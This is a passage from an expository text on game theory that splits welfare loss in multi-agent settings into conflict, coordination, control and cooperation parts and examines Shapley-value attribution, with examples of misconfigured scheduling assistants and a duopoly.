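| Matching pennies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two parts are never negative and always add up to the whole loss. For the passengers, they add up to 2.5, whereas the bounds of Sourbut and colleagues add up to 4.42. The conflict part is zero exactly when a single outcome is everyone's favourite, and the coordination part is zero exactly when the players reach the highest welfare available. In matching pennies, welfare is the same at every outcome, so the coordination part is always zero.

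Stavrianos proposes the conflict part, with a minus sign, as a measure of alignment, but doesn't claim that it is the only correct one. The measure shares some of CA's faults. If we multiply Bo's utilities by 4, the loss from conflict between Ada and Bo rises from 3 to 8. The measure depends only on the best outcomes, so adding an outcome of shared ruin doesn't change it, but adding an implausible jackpot does. Suppose that agent 2 in the prisoner's dilemma could give up 200 to give agent 1 a prize of 100. It would never do so, yet ideal welfare rises from 1 to 50.5, while maximal welfare stays at 0.95. Stavrianos expects this of any measure that depends on the whole game and not on how people play it, because the game alone doesn't determine which outcomes are plausible.

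The identity also doesn't measure control, because it uses only one payoff table. In the principals' table, Ada and Bo lose 5 from the afternoon call whether Ada's assistant has the wrong settings or two loyal assistants settled on the worse slot, so both losses count as coordination. In the agents' table, the wrong settings produce no loss, because the assistants have reached their own ideal.

We can bring control in by comparing the two tables:

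principals' regret = agents' regret + the remaining difference

If we attribute the difference to control, the wrong settings account for all of the 5 (5 = 0 + 5), and the loyal assistants' loss comes entirely from cooperation (5 = 5 + 0). But in the case where the two failures cancelled, Ada's assistant had the wrong settings, and the assistants still settled on the morning, which was 11 short of their own best result and the best result for Ada and Bo. The identity then becomes 0 = 11 − 11, which attributes a gain of 11 to a misconfigured assistant. The identity also assumes that a unit in one table is worth the same as a unit in the other. Theorem 1 avoids a negative term for misalignment by assuming the worst about every disagreement, so it gives only a bound.

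### Averaging over the order of repairs

Another approach is to calculate how much of the loss each repair would recover. In the duopoly with sales-minded managers, the result depended on the order of the repairs. Control accounted for 69 per cent of the loss if we corrected it first and 11 per cent if we corrected it second. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common problem in economics whenever several causes combine in a nonlinear way. Its remedy is to average each cause's contribution over all the orders.

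The average is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a coalition's gains among its members. Here the members are the repairs. Averaged over the two orders, making the managers loyal recovers 0.018 per owner and cooperation recovers 0.027, so control accounts for 40 per cent of the loss and cooperation for 60 per cent. The gains from each repair alone add up to 0.071, but both repairs together recover only 0.045. The method divides the overlap of 0.026 equally between them.

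These shares are unique in that only one rule divides the full amount and also meets three conditions. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham state this theorem in *The Shapley Value*.

- *Symmetry*: two repairs that always add the same amount get the same share.
- *Dummy player*: a repair that never adds anything gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: if we add two losses together, such as those of two years, each repair's amounts add up too.

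*On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* recounts that Shapley's original 1953 proof was for games in which groups gain at least as much together as apart. The duopoly's repairs overlap, so it is not such a game, but the more general theorem covers it.

The theorem makes the shares unique once we have accepted the conditions and fixed the list of repairs, but the game determines neither. Suppose we count each manager's loyalty as a separate repair, which gives three repairs and six orders. If only one manager still has a bonus and the managers cooperate, that manager's firm does all the selling, and the owners average 0.12. Averaging over the six orders, control's share of the loss is 44 per cent instead of 40, although nothing about the firms has changed. A variant by Guillermo Owen, which averages over groups of repairs before dividing each group's share, restores the 40 per cent, but someone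 still has to choose the groups.

A share may also be hard to interpret as blame. When the firms compete on price, making the managers loyal first increases the loss, and the average assigns about −23 per cent of the loss to control and 123 per cent to cooperation.

Researchers face similar choices when they use such methods to find out which AI agent in a team contributed most. Earlier methods mostly fixed these choices in advance, so *Agents that Matter* (2026) tests how changing the setup of the game affects the agents' scores. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that there is no correct answer to check the scores against. It instead removes or corrupts an agent and measures how much worse the team does. This test is imperfect, since removing a useful agent may make no difference if another can do the same work.

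Averaging also requires a definite answer to what would happen after each repair, and a game with several equilibria may not provide one. Take the afternoon call that Ada and Bo got because of the old settings. The assistants already cooperate perfectly, so improving cooperation alone changes nothing, and making both repairs recovers the full 5. The effect of correcting only the settings depends on what the loyal assistants would then do:

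| Loyal assistants would | Change in welfare from correcting the settings alone | Loss due to control | Loss due to cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle on the morning | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Settle on the afternoon | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Choose at random, as in the third equilibrium | −5 | 0 | 5 |

The share of the loss attributed to control failures is 100, 50 or 0 per cent depending on the row, although the settings, preferences and booking are the same in every row. Choosing a row requires knowing how two loyal assistants would have agreed on a slot, which can't be worked out from the payoff tables or the behaviour of the misconfigured pair.
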